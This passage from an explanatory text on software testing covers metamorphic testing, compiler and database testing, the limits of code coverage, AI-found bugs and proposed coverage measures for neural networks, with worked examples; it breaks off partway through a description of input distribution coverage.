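For x₁ = 1, the program returns about 0.8417. The follow-up input is π − 1, or about 2.1416, and the program returns about 0.8800. The gap is much too large to be a rounding error, so the tester has found a bug without knowing that the correct answer is about 0.8415. The test doesn't reveal which output is further off. (It is the second. Leaving out the later terms matters more when x is larger.)

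The sine function also satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x), but testing this relation would not reveal the bug. Each of the three terms changes sign when x does, so the faulty program satisfies the relation for every x. A metamorphic relation can reveal only errors that violate it, however many inputs the tester tries.

*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment with a different faulty sine program. The program gave correct answers for 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2, the values a tester is most likely to know. The experiment used each value as a source input for ten metamorphic relations, and half of the 50 checks failed. The relation sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) failed for none of the five values, sin(x) = sin(π − x) failed for two, and a more complicated relation between several angles failed for all five.

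It is hard to predict which relations will work best. Chen, Kuo and colleagues also describe a study of 21 deliberately broken versions of a shortest-route program, each tested with 1,000 pairs of inputs. Swapping the start and end points exposed more failures than renumbering the points in the network. They suggest this is because swapping makes the program search from the opposite end, whereas renumbering leaves the search steps much the same. The more two runs differ, the less likely a bug is to affect both outputs in the same way.

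The sine relations are theorems, so any real violation is an error. Testers of neural networks often have to rely on weaker rules that can have legitimate exceptions, such as the rule that a paraphrased question should receive the same answer.

### Changing code that never runs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) presents a way to produce exact relations for compilers. For example, when the bill-splitting function from the first section runs share(60, 3, 0), a bill of 60 for three people with no vouchers, it skips both the line that subtracts vouchers and the line that applies the discount. Deleting those lines would change the answer for other bills, but for this one the answer must still be 20.

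Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I. They may differ on other inputs. If a compiler is correct, the compiled versions of P and Q must also agree on I. Regehr's *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* relates this method to metamorphic testing. The compiler is the system under test, P is the source input, and Q is the follow-up input. Regehr, who co-wrote Csmith, warns that he may be biased because his own work is so close to this method.

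Deleting code that doesn't run on a given input can reveal compiler bugs. The compiler has to produce a program that works on all inputs, so it analyses the unused lines too, and removing them can change which optimisations it applies to the rest of the program.

Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion, which works in three steps:

1. Orion compiles a program without optimisation, runs it on the chosen inputs, and records the outputs. A code coverage tool records which lines ran.
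2. It randomly deletes some of the statements that did not run. It makes about eight different versions of each program in this way.
3. It compiles every version at several levels of optimisation, runs the results on the same inputs, and reports any output that differs from the recorded one.

Orion uses coverage to find code it can safely change, rather than to judge how thorough a test suite is. Deleting unexecuted statements introduces no undefined behaviour as long as the original program had none, so Orion doesn't need the elaborate precautions that Csmith takes. Orion has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with at least 30,000 for Csmith.

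Orion found one of the bugs in Clang, LLVM's C compiler, by altering a small program from GCC's test suite that Clang had always compiled correctly. The program passes some small records to a function that checks ten values and stops the program if any is wrong. All ten were right, so none of the stop commands ran. Orion deleted five of them, which made the function short enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it. This copying caused two other optimisations to conflict.

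According to LLVM's developers, the first optimisation combined several steps into one four-byte read, although the record was only three bytes long. The second treated that read as undefined behaviour because it went past the end of the record, and Clang then left out instructions needed to fill in the record. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning". To find it, a reviewer would have had to consider both optimisations together, and the bug arose only in functions below a certain length.

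In 11 months, Le and colleagues found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM that the developers confirmed as new and distinct, and the developers fixed 110 of them. Of the 147, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes and 19 made compilation extremely slow. Their tool, Orion, found about as many miscompilations in GCC as Csmith had found over several years, even though the developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith had found. At least one of Orion's bugs also affected ordinary software, since someone else later reported that it had caused GCC to miscompile a film player. UC Davis's *EMI Project* page, which covers this and later work, lists 1,602 bugs in the two compilers, 1,007 of them fixed.

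Orion still relied on Csmith. Of the 195 reports that Le and colleagues filed, 191 came from altered Csmith programs, three from the compilers' test suites and one from an existing open-source project. Altered versions of real projects produced many other suspicious differences, but the researchers could rarely shorten the programs enough to report them.

Orion can also miss a bug that affects the original and altered programs in the same way. It takes its expected output from a compilation without optimisation, which is usually safer but not always correct. Yang and colleagues found 11 miscompilation bugs in GCC and LLVM that occurred even with optimisation switched off.

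### Splitting a database query

A database system stores tables and answers queries about them, usually written in SQL. Fuzzers had already found many crashes in popular database systems, but Rigger and Su noted in *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) that logic bugs, such as returning the wrong rows, remained mostly unaddressed. If a query returns 41 rows instead of 42, nothing crashes and the result looks normal, so the user would have to know what was in the table to notice the missing row.

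Differential testing of database systems is difficult because each system has its own version of SQL. In slides for a 2020 talk on query partitioning, Rigger quotes CockroachDB's developers as saying they could not use PostgreSQL as an oracle because the two systems interpret some queries slightly differently.

Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, instead split one query into parts whose results must add up. In SQL, a condition can be true, false or NULL, which means unknown. Suppose that a table contains three guests, Ana aged 34, Ben aged 12, and Cem, whose age is missing. The condition "age is greater than 18" is true for Ana, false for Ben and NULL for Cem. Their tool, SQLancer, runs four queries:

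| Query | Correct result |
|---|---|
| All guests | Ana, Ben, Cem |
| Guests for whom the condition is true | Ana |
| Guests for whom the condition is false | Ben |
| Guests for whom the condition is NULL | Cem |

Every row must appear in the results of exactly one of the last three queries, so their combined results must match the first query's. The same idea works for some calculations. For example, the sum of a column over the whole table must equal the total of the sums over the three parts.

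The method exposed a bug in MySQL, a widely used database system. In a query that matched values from two tables, MySQL failed to return a matching row. The row appeared when SQLancer queried all combinations of rows without a condition, but it was missing from all three parts.

Rigger and Su found 175 bugs with this method in systems including MySQL, SQLite, TiDB and CockroachDB. Developers had fixed 125 of them by the time the paper appeared. Seventy-seven of the 175 were logic bugs, and the others caused crashes or unexpected error messages. Rigger (2022) reports that he had found more than 450 previously unknown bugs with SQLancer, which also includes other methods.

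This check still misses some logic bugs. If a database wrongly treated 12 as greater than 18, it would put Ben in the first part instead of the second, but the three parts would still add up to the full table. The check would also miss a bug that removed Ben from both the full query's result and the parts. The relation also restricts which queries testers can use. Jiang and Su argue in *Detecting Logic Bugs in Database Engines via Equivalent Expression Transformation* that methods that manipulate whole queries can't handle complex ones, and they propose changing individual expressions inside a query instead.

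Applying the method to a new database also takes work, because the tester needs a generator that writes valid queries in that database's version of SQL. *Scaling Automated Database System Testing* (2025) estimates that this can take weeks, which deters many developers. It presents SQLancer++, a platform designed to apply the same kinds of tests to any database that supports a common subset of SQL.

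## How much does code coverage say about the bugs that remain?

No test can reveal a bug in code it never runs, but a bug can also survive in code that the tests have run in every possible order. For example, this C function should return a whole number's distance from zero:

```
int distance(int x) {
    if (x < 0)
        x = -x;
    return x;
}
```

Together, the tests distance(5) and distance(−5) achieve 100 per cent line, branch and path coverage, but the function is still wrong for one input. On most computers, an int has 32 bits and ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the line `x = -x` works for every negative number except the lowest, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit. The C standard leaves the result undefined, and the function usually returns the same negative number.

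The 0xdeadbeef bug from the first section was just as rare, but a coverage report would have shown that no test had taken its branch. For this bug, the report shows no gap and coverage can't guide a fuzzer towards the faulty input, because −2,147,483,647 takes the same branch as −5. AFL might find it anyway, since it tries extreme integers, but it would also need a sanitizer that detects arithmetic overflow.

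### Full branch coverage in SQLite

The developers of SQLite, a widely used database system, have pursued coverage about as far as anyone. *How SQLite Is Tested* describes a program of about 156,000 lines with 590 times as much test code. One of its test suites, TH3, takes every branch in the core of the program in both directions. The developers count branches in the compiled machine code, so each condition within a line counts separately. They give this example:

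```
if( a>b && c!=25 ){ d++; }
```

Full branch coverage of this line takes at least three tests: one where a is not greater than b, one where a is greater than b and c is 25, and one where a is greater than b and c is not 25. TH3 also achieves full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These figures apply only to the core. Extensions such as full-text search have lower coverage, according to SQLite's page on TH3.

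When AFL appeared, fuzzers still found many problems in SQLite. Most of AFL's discoveries were failed assertions, which are checks in the code for conditions that programmers expect always to hold. AFL also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong results. SQLite's developers later built their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, which alters a query and the database file at the same time. It found obscure faults that earlier fuzzers had missed because they altered only one of the two. Rigger, whose query-splitting method appeared in the previous section, found many wrong answers from SQLite, although a good number were in features not yet released.

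The developers don't count how many of these bugs were in the fully covered core, so we can't tell from SQLite's record how many bugs full coverage typically leaves behind. But the record shows that programmers who take coverage very seriously still need fuzzers. Most of SQLite's testing time now goes to fuzzing.

SQLite's developers also describe a tension between full coverage and resistance to fuzzing. Careful programmers often add defensive checks for situations they believe are impossible. No test can take a branch that really is impossible, so a programmer who wants 100 per cent coverage has a reason to delete the check. If the situation was possible after all, a fuzzer may then find an input that causes it. SQLite keeps its defensive checks and marks them in the code, so that during most testing the program stops if a supposedly impossible situation occurs.

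Full test coverage still helps after a fuzzer has found a bug, because it lets the developers fix the bug quickly with little risk of introducing another.

### Comparing test suites of the same size

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied whether test suites with more coverage detect more bugs. They drew 31,000 random test suites, each with 3 to 3,000 tests, from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs. The largest program had 724,000 lines.

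To measure how well each suite detected bugs, they used mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition or a missing function call. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. The researchers then calculated Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of suites and checks whether the one with more coverage also detected more mutants. If the two measures agree on C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then, leaving ties aside,

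τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree on every pair, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half the pairs, as they would by chance.

Across suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending on the program and the type of coverage. But a suite with more tests usually covers more code and has more chances to detect a mutant. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always weakened. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Even at 0.46, the suite with more coverage was still better in about 73 per cent of pairs.

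They also calculated the share of mutants each suite detected among those in the lines it ran, which measures how thoroughly a suite tests the code it reaches. For the database system HSQLDB, τ between coverage and this share was −0.35, even across suites of all sizes. The suites with more coverage ran a lot of additional code without checking it well.

Stricter types of coverage were hardly more informative than line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore questioned the US aviation rule that requires full MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software. Their evidence is limited, because they measured a related type of coverage instead of MC/DC and their test suites rarely came close to 100 per cent. They also left out every mutant that the developers' complete test suite missed, assuming that it behaved exactly like the original program. In Apache POI this removed 35 per cent of the mutants,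 probably including some real errors that were especially hard to detect.

Six years later, Holmes co-wrote a critique of this kind of experiment, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that holding the number of tests fixed is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise parts of the program, and the number of tests follows from that, so size and coverage rise together. Holding one constant is therefore bound to weaken the other's apparent relationship with bug detection.

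There is a further problem in studies that record only whether a suite detects one particular bug. Suppose that K of the N available tests detect the bug. A random suite of n tests then detects it with probability

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tests from N. For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests detect it. A random tenth of the tests has about a 90 per cent chance of leaving out any one of those 23, so it misses the bug with a probability of roughly 0.9^23, or 9 per cent. If 91 per cent of suites detect the bug, there is little variation left for coverage to explain, and even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.56. This objection doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants detected, but it does apply to a later study that followed their approach.

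The critique includes an experiment on 231 real bugs. For each bug, the researchers went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new. The resulting suites detected more bugs than equally large suites chosen purely at random. But when the researchers started with a suite that detected a bug and reduced it to the tests needed for full coverage, it often no longer detected the bug, because the tests that caught it had added no coverage and were discarded. Once coverage was complete, it helped to keep choosing tests by the mutants they detected.

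### Does the fuzzer with more coverage find more bugs?

Fuzzers can produce millions of inputs, so the number of tests matters less than which parts of the program they reach. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs. Each fuzzer ran 20 times on each program, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs using software and the work of two engineers. In seven of the programs, no fuzzer found a bug, even though the researchers had favoured versions with many known bugs.

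Böhme and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.91 between the number of branches a fuzzer had covered and the number of bugs it had found. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because they measured both totals throughout each run, and neither can go down. They therefore also ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found. These rankings had a correlation of only 0.50, so the fuzzer that covered the most code was often not the one that found the most bugs.

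The timing of the discoveries helps to explain the difference. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers covered most of the branches they would reach in 23 hours, partly because they started from good seeds. After that, coverage rose slowly while bugs kept appearing. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the bugs turned up in the last two thirds of the testing, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 per cent. They conclude that a fuzzer may still find bugs after saturation, when coverage is near its maximum and further tests can't raise it. Reaching a faulty line may not trigger the bug, because the program may have to execute certain other statements first.

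However, bug counts are an unreliable way to rank fuzzers. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data for nine of the fuzzers on 16 test set-ups. They repeatedly split the set-ups into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They did the same with new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with 138 known bugs put back in.

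| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | 2022 data | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs found | By bugs found | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs found | 0.63 | 0.61 |

In the 2022 data, ranking fuzzers by coverage on half the programs predicted their bug ranking on the other half better than ranking them by bugs did. Bugs are so rare that a fuzzer can do well or badly depending on which few programs contain bugs it is good at finding. With a single program in each half, the agreement between bug rankings was only 0.07. Much of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found may therefore come from noise in the bug counts rather than from a weakness in coverage. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, the two measures were about equally good predictors.

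Madadi and colleagues give testers good reason to use coverage when choosing between fuzzers. But a reliable ranking of fuzzers doesn't show how many bugs the best one has missed, and estimating that number is a separate statistical problem. Two programs can both have 90 per cent coverage when one has no bugs left and the other has dozens.

### Bugs found by AI systems

Code often remains untested because nobody has connected a fuzzer to it. To fuzz a library, someone has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library's functions. Böck's program for feeding files to OpenSSL was one. Google has used LLMs to write fuzz targets for projects in OSS-Fuzz. These targets reached code that the existing ones had not, and in 2024 Google reported that one had exposed a roughly 20-year-old flaw in OpenSSL, which years of fuzzing after Heartbleed had not found.

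In April 2026, Anthropic described a 16-year-old bug that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Reaching more code would not have helped, because the bug depended on an extreme value, like the error in the distance function. FFmpeg numbered the slices that make up a video frame, but it also used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If a frame had enough slices, a real one received that number, and FFmpeg could then write outside the permitted memory. Normal videos have far fewer slices per frame, and coverage gives a fuzzer no sign that adding another slice brings it closer to the bug.

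The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a computer over a network. These two cases show that an AI system can find bugs that survived decades of testing and human review. But Anthropic chose them to show what its own product can do, so they don't indicate how often the model misses a bug.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reports that only 8 per cent of the 14,090 findings from its NOVA system fall into categories suited to fuzzers. This would mean NOVA mostly complements fuzzing. But the company named no affected project, so outsiders can't check how many findings are false positives. The figure also depends on what NOVA looks for, so it doesn't measure the share of all bugs that fuzzers miss.

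Testing an AI system on known flaws gives a better idea of what it overlooks. Forescout, another security company, found that its system rediscovered 33 of 82 known flaws, about 40 per cent. Known flaws may differ from undiscovered ones, but a project that relied on this system alone would probably still have many of its bugs.

Fuzzers and AI reviewers therefore have different weaknesses. A fuzzer misses bugs in code that its targets don't reach, bugs that require a rare value or combination of events, and wrong results that its oracle accepts. An AI reviewer can reason about a rare value without generating it by chance, but it can overlook a mistake in code it has read, as human reviewers do. A coverage report at least shows which code no fuzzer input has reached. AI reviewers have no comparable report, because a list of the files they opened doesn't show which possible errors they considered.

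## What could count as coverage in a neural network?

A code coverage report is useful because it shows which code the tests have missed. For a neural network it rarely shows any gaps, because a single test usually runs all the code. The following Python function is a complete network with three neurons. It should return the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and any answer within 0.05 of that number counts as correct.

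```
def larger(x1, x2):
    h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
    h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
    h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
    return (h1 + h2 + h3 + 1) / 2
```

Each "max(0, ...)" is a ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative sums with zero. The neuron h1 is on (above zero) when x1 is the larger number, h2 is on when x2 is larger, and h3 is on when the two numbers add up to more than 1. The network handles some inputs perfectly and fails on others:

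| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Any one of these tests runs every line, and the function has no "if" statements whose branches a test could miss. If a programmer had written each neuron as an "if" statement, the function would give the same outputs, but a coverage tool would report whether the tests had switched each neuron on and off. As with the two ways of checking for the word "FUZZ", how much a coverage report shows depends on how the code is written. In practice, programmers compute a whole layer of neurons with one instruction, so the report shows nothing about individual neurons.

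Researchers have proposed many replacements for code coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject published since 2017. Some of the replacements measure what happens inside the network, and others measure the range of its inputs or outputs. Researchers who propose these measures generally assume that tests are more likely to expose errors if they explore more of a model's behaviour.

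### Neuron coverage

Ren and colleagues give a general formula for measures based on neurons. A researcher divides the network into units, such as single neurons or groups of them, and chooses a rule φ that scores how well the tests have covered each unit, often just 1 or 0. Coverage is the average score:

coverage = (sum of φ over all units) / (number of units).

For neuron coverage, the units are single neurons. If N is the set of neurons, T is the test suite and t is a threshold, then

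NC(T) = |{n in N : n's activation exceeds t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. With a threshold of 0, the tests (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) switch on all three neurons between them, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent. The network passes both tests. The measure has reached saturation, and it gives the tester no reason to try (0.6, 0.2).

Neuron coverage is closer to line coverage than to branch coverage, because it checks only whether each neuron has been on. If each neuron were written as an "if" statement, these two tests would cover five of the six branches. They would miss the branch where h3 stays off, which is the one the failing input (0.6, 0.2) takes.

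The score also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.75, the same two tests cover none of the neurons, because no activation exceeds 0.5. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. Where layers had different ranges, they first rescaled each layer's activations so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The most active neuron in a layer then always counts as covered, even if its original activation was tiny. They report that all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons in three small networks. A full set of test files for detecting malicious PDFs reached 100 per cent.

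A test set can also reach high neuron coverage while leaving out many kinds of input. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues tested ten digit-reading networks using only images of the digit 0, and neuron coverage was above 90 per cent for every network.

Neuron coverage counts a neuron as soon as one image activates it. MNIST has about a thousand test images of each digit, and the zeros probably vary enough for nearly every neuron to be active on at least one of them. This can happen even though different digits activate different neurons. In one of Pei and colleagues' networks, a typical image activated about 84 of 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

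### Bins, boundaries and top neurons

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several stricter measures. For k-multisection coverage, the tester first runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation. The tester then divides that range into k equal bins and counts how many bins the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of bins reached, over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

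In the three-neuron network, suppose that each neuron's training range is 0 to 1 and k is 5. Across the tests (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), h1 and h2 each take the values 0 and 0.5, while h3 takes only 0.5. The tests therefore reach 5 of the 15 bins, or 33 per cent, which seems a fairer description of two tests than 100 per cent.

But tests can easily reach every bin and still miss the failure. For example, the five inputs (1, y) and the five inputs (x, 1), with x and y taking the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, together reach all 15 bins. The correct answer is 1 for all ten tests, and the network gets them all right because it is accurate whenever the two numbers add up to more than 1.

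One test can reach at most one of each neuron's k bins, so full coverage takes at least k tests, and almost any single test scores about 1/k. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) object that such a measure is little help in deciding which individual test is worth adding.

Ma and colleagues set k, the number of bins per neuron, to 1,000 and 10,000. In three small networks, the MNIST test images reached 65 to 70 per cent of the bins when k was 1,000, but only 37 to 40 per cent when k was 10,000. On two larger networks that classify photographs, 5,000 images reached 14 and 23 per cent of the bins when k was 10,000. They could not have reached more than 50 per cent, because each image reaches at most one bin per neuron. A coverage score therefore means little unless the reader knows k and the number of tests.

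Boundary coverage instead looks for activations outside the training range. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training activation and one above its highest:

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × |N|).

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions. In the example, neither the variant nor the original measure can rise above zero if both inputs stay between 0 and 1. The input (1.5, 0.2) pushes h1 to 1.3 and covers one of the six regions, but nobody designed the network for that input. Even a tester who accepts such inputs can't get above 50 per cent on the original measure, because a ReLU never outputs less than 0 and so the three lower regions are unreachable. Ma and colleagues expected ordinary inputs to reach these regions rarely, and the 5,000 photographs covered only 3 and 4 per cent of them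 in the two larger networks.

Top-k coverage counts a neuron if it is among the k most active in its layer on at least one test. For k = 1, h1 and h3 tie for most active on the input (1, 0.5), and h2 and h3 tie on (0.5, 1). If ties count, as they do in the definition that *DeepGini* (2019) uses, the two tests again score 100 per cent.

### Borrowing from aviation software

These measures all treat neurons separately, although a neuron's output depends on the layer before it. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the aviation standard that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Their version treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions.

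Their closest equivalent to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage. Two tests cover a pair of neurons (a, b) in adjacent layers if

1. a switches on or off between the two tests,
2. no other neuron in a's layer switches, and
3. b switches.

For example, suppose the three-neuron network had a second layer containing g = ReLU(h1 + h3 − 0.6). Between the inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5), h1 stays at 0.4 and h2 stays at 0, but h3 goes from 0 to 0.4. This switches g on, so the two tests cover the pair (h3, g). The pair (h1, g) is much harder to cover, because h2 switches on whenever h1 switches off as a result of x2 becoming larger than x1. The only way to avoid this is to use a test in which x1 and x2 are exactly equal, which random testing would hardly ever produce.

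A neuron can also change a great deal without switching, so Sun and colleagues defined three more criteria:

| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes value, with no switch in its layer | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes value, with no switch in its layer | Changes value without switching |

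The tester decides how large a change in value must be. In the researchers' experiments, the later neuron's value had to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They say they chose these figures by trial and error.

Coverage is the share of neuron pairs that the tests cover, and two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs. For networks with a few hundred neurons, Sun and colleagues searched for suitable tests with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each calculation took less than a second, but a million of them could take more than a week, and calculations for a larger network would be slower. Considering only the ten strongest connections into each neuron gave similar results with less computation. For a large image classifier, they sampled 2,000 pairs,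 each pairing a group of neurons in one layer with a single neuron in the next, and used a faster search that can miss solutions.

Sign-sign coverage did better than neuron coverage in the experiment with digits. It rose steadily as Sun and colleagues added images of 1, then 2, and so on. They concluded that it measures how many tests are meaningfully different. However, each new digit added about a thousand images, and more images make more pairs of tests, so part of the rise may come from the larger test suite.

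*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes measures of this kind as more likely than the others to become part of the certification of safety-critical systems. But they only partly resemble MC/DC. In aircraft software, a test can also check whether a condition has its intended effect. The two tests above show that h3 can switch g on, without showing whether that effect is intended.

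### Activation patterns as code paths

The closest match to a code path is the complete pattern of neurons that are on and off for a given input. If that pattern is fixed, every ReLU either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear function. The set of inputs that share a pattern is called a linear region. The three-neuron network has four:

| Inputs | Neurons on | What the network computes |
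|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2, sum above 1 | h1, h3 | x1 |
| x2 > x1, sum above 1 | h2, h3 | x2 |
| x1 > x2, sum below 1 | h1 | (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 |
| x2 > x1, sum below 1 | h2 | (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 |

The tests (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) visit only the first two of the four regions, so pattern coverage is 50 per cent. The network uses the wrong formula in both unvisited regions, and the failure at (0.6, 0.2) is in the third.

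Testing an input in every region would still not guarantee finding the failure. For the input (0.6, 0.35), the network returns 0.625, which is within 0.05 of the right answer, so it passes. By symmetry it also passes on (0.35, 0.6). With these two tests, the suite covers all four patterns and the network passes every test, but it still fails on (0.6, 0.2), which is in the same region as (0.6, 0.35). Code paths have the same limitation, because a single path can produce both right and wrong outputs, as in the function that fails only on the lowest integer.

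These patterns are much harder to count, though. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, and some algebra shows which ones can occur here: h1 and h2 are never on together, and both are off only when the inputs are equal. A network with 16,000 ReLU neurons has up to 2^16,000 patterns, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Most may be impossible, but there is no practical way to list the rest, so a tester can't calculate what percentage the tests have covered. Sun and colleagues consider full pattern coverage computationally intractable and compare it to covering every path in a program.

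Recording less detail doesn't necessarily help. Ma and colleagues also counted patterns that included only the most active neuron in each layer. On the two larger networks, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns, so a fuzzer that kept every input with a new pattern would have kept nearly every photograph. AFL avoids this problem by not tracking complete paths through the code. On a smaller digit-recognition network, with 52 neurons, 10,000 images produced only 76 patterns.

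Regions in a ReLU network also differ from branches in that the formulas on the two sides of a boundary always agree on the boundary itself, whereas a program can do completely unrelated things on the two sides of an "if" statement. For example, x1 and (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 are equal whenever the inputs add up to 1. The network's error is therefore zero at the edge of the third region and grows gradually as the inputs move away from it, so a test just across the boundary would produce a new pattern but would probably pass.

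The biggest difference is that a coverage gap is easier to interpret in ordinary software than in a neural network. If no test of the bill-splitting function has used a voucher, the programmer knows which test to write and what the answer should be. In the three-neuron network, the boundary where x1 equals x2 is also meaningful, because the answer switches from one input to the other there. But the boundary where the inputs add up to 1 has nothing to do with finding the larger number. In a trained network, someone who learns that some combination of neurons has never been on together usually still doesn't know which test to write or what answer to expect.

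Pei and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that neurons tend to detect separate features, so an image that activates both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron might reveal how a network handles clowns. But they note that testers can't always match a neuron to a particular feature.

### Distance from the training data

Kim and colleagues measured how far a test's activations are from those seen in training, rather than counting parts of the network. They call the list of activations for an input its activation trace, and the difference between a new input's trace and the training traces the input's surprise adequacy. In their view, a good test suite should include inputs that range from familiar to quite unusual by this measure.

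One version, for networks that sort inputs into classes, uses ordinary geometric distance:

DSA(x) = a / b.

Here a is the distance from x's trace to the nearest training trace in the class the network assigns to x, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. A high value means that x is far from the training examples of its assigned class, compared with the gap between classes.

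Suppose the three-neuron network only has to identify which number is larger, and its training set contained only (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Their traces are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which are about 0.71 apart. The input (0.6, 0.2) has the trace (0.4, 0, 0), which is about 0.51 from the first training trace, so its surprise is 0.51/0.71, or about 0.72. The input (0.9, 0.4) is much less surprising, at 0.28.

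The other version, which also works for tasks without classes, estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. If f(x) is that estimated density, then

LSA(x) = −log f(x),

so rare activations receive a high value. Estimating the density for every neuron would be expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore used one layer at a time and left out neurons whose activations hardly varied, which means that the tester has to choose a layer.

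To turn surprise into coverage, the tester sets an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 1 and five buckets, (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4) fill two of the five, or 40 per cent. The limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being relevant. Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. A higher limit adds buckets for increasingly irrelevant inputs, so the meaning of 100 per cent coverage depends on the limit chosen.

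Surprise also reduces each test to a single number. The inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) are in different linear regions, but both have a surprise of 0.72, so once one is in the suite, the other adds nothing to coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) avoids reducing each test to one number by measuring how the activations of a whole layer are distributed across the test suite.

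### Covering the inputs instead

A tester can also ignore the neurons and ask how much of the input space the tests cover. This is simple for the three-neuron network. Dividing each input's range into thirds gives nine squares, of which (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) occupy two. The failure at (0.6, 0.2) is in an empty square, and this gap is easy to understand: no test has combined a middling first number with a small second one. (The same square also contains (0.65, 0.3), which the network gets right, so filling it might not expose the failure.)

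Dividing up the inputs in this way is hopeless for images, which have thousands of pixels and mostly look like noise if the pixels are random. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, in *Input Distribution Coverage*, get around this with a variational autoencoder, a separate neural network that learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from it. The method has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the same inputs as the network under test. Ideally, each number in the compressed list then corresponds to one feature of the inputs, such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit.
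2. Reject any test that doesn't resemble the training inputs.
3. Compress the remaining tests and divide the range of each number into sections.
4. Count how many combinations of sections the tests include, taking only a few features at a time.

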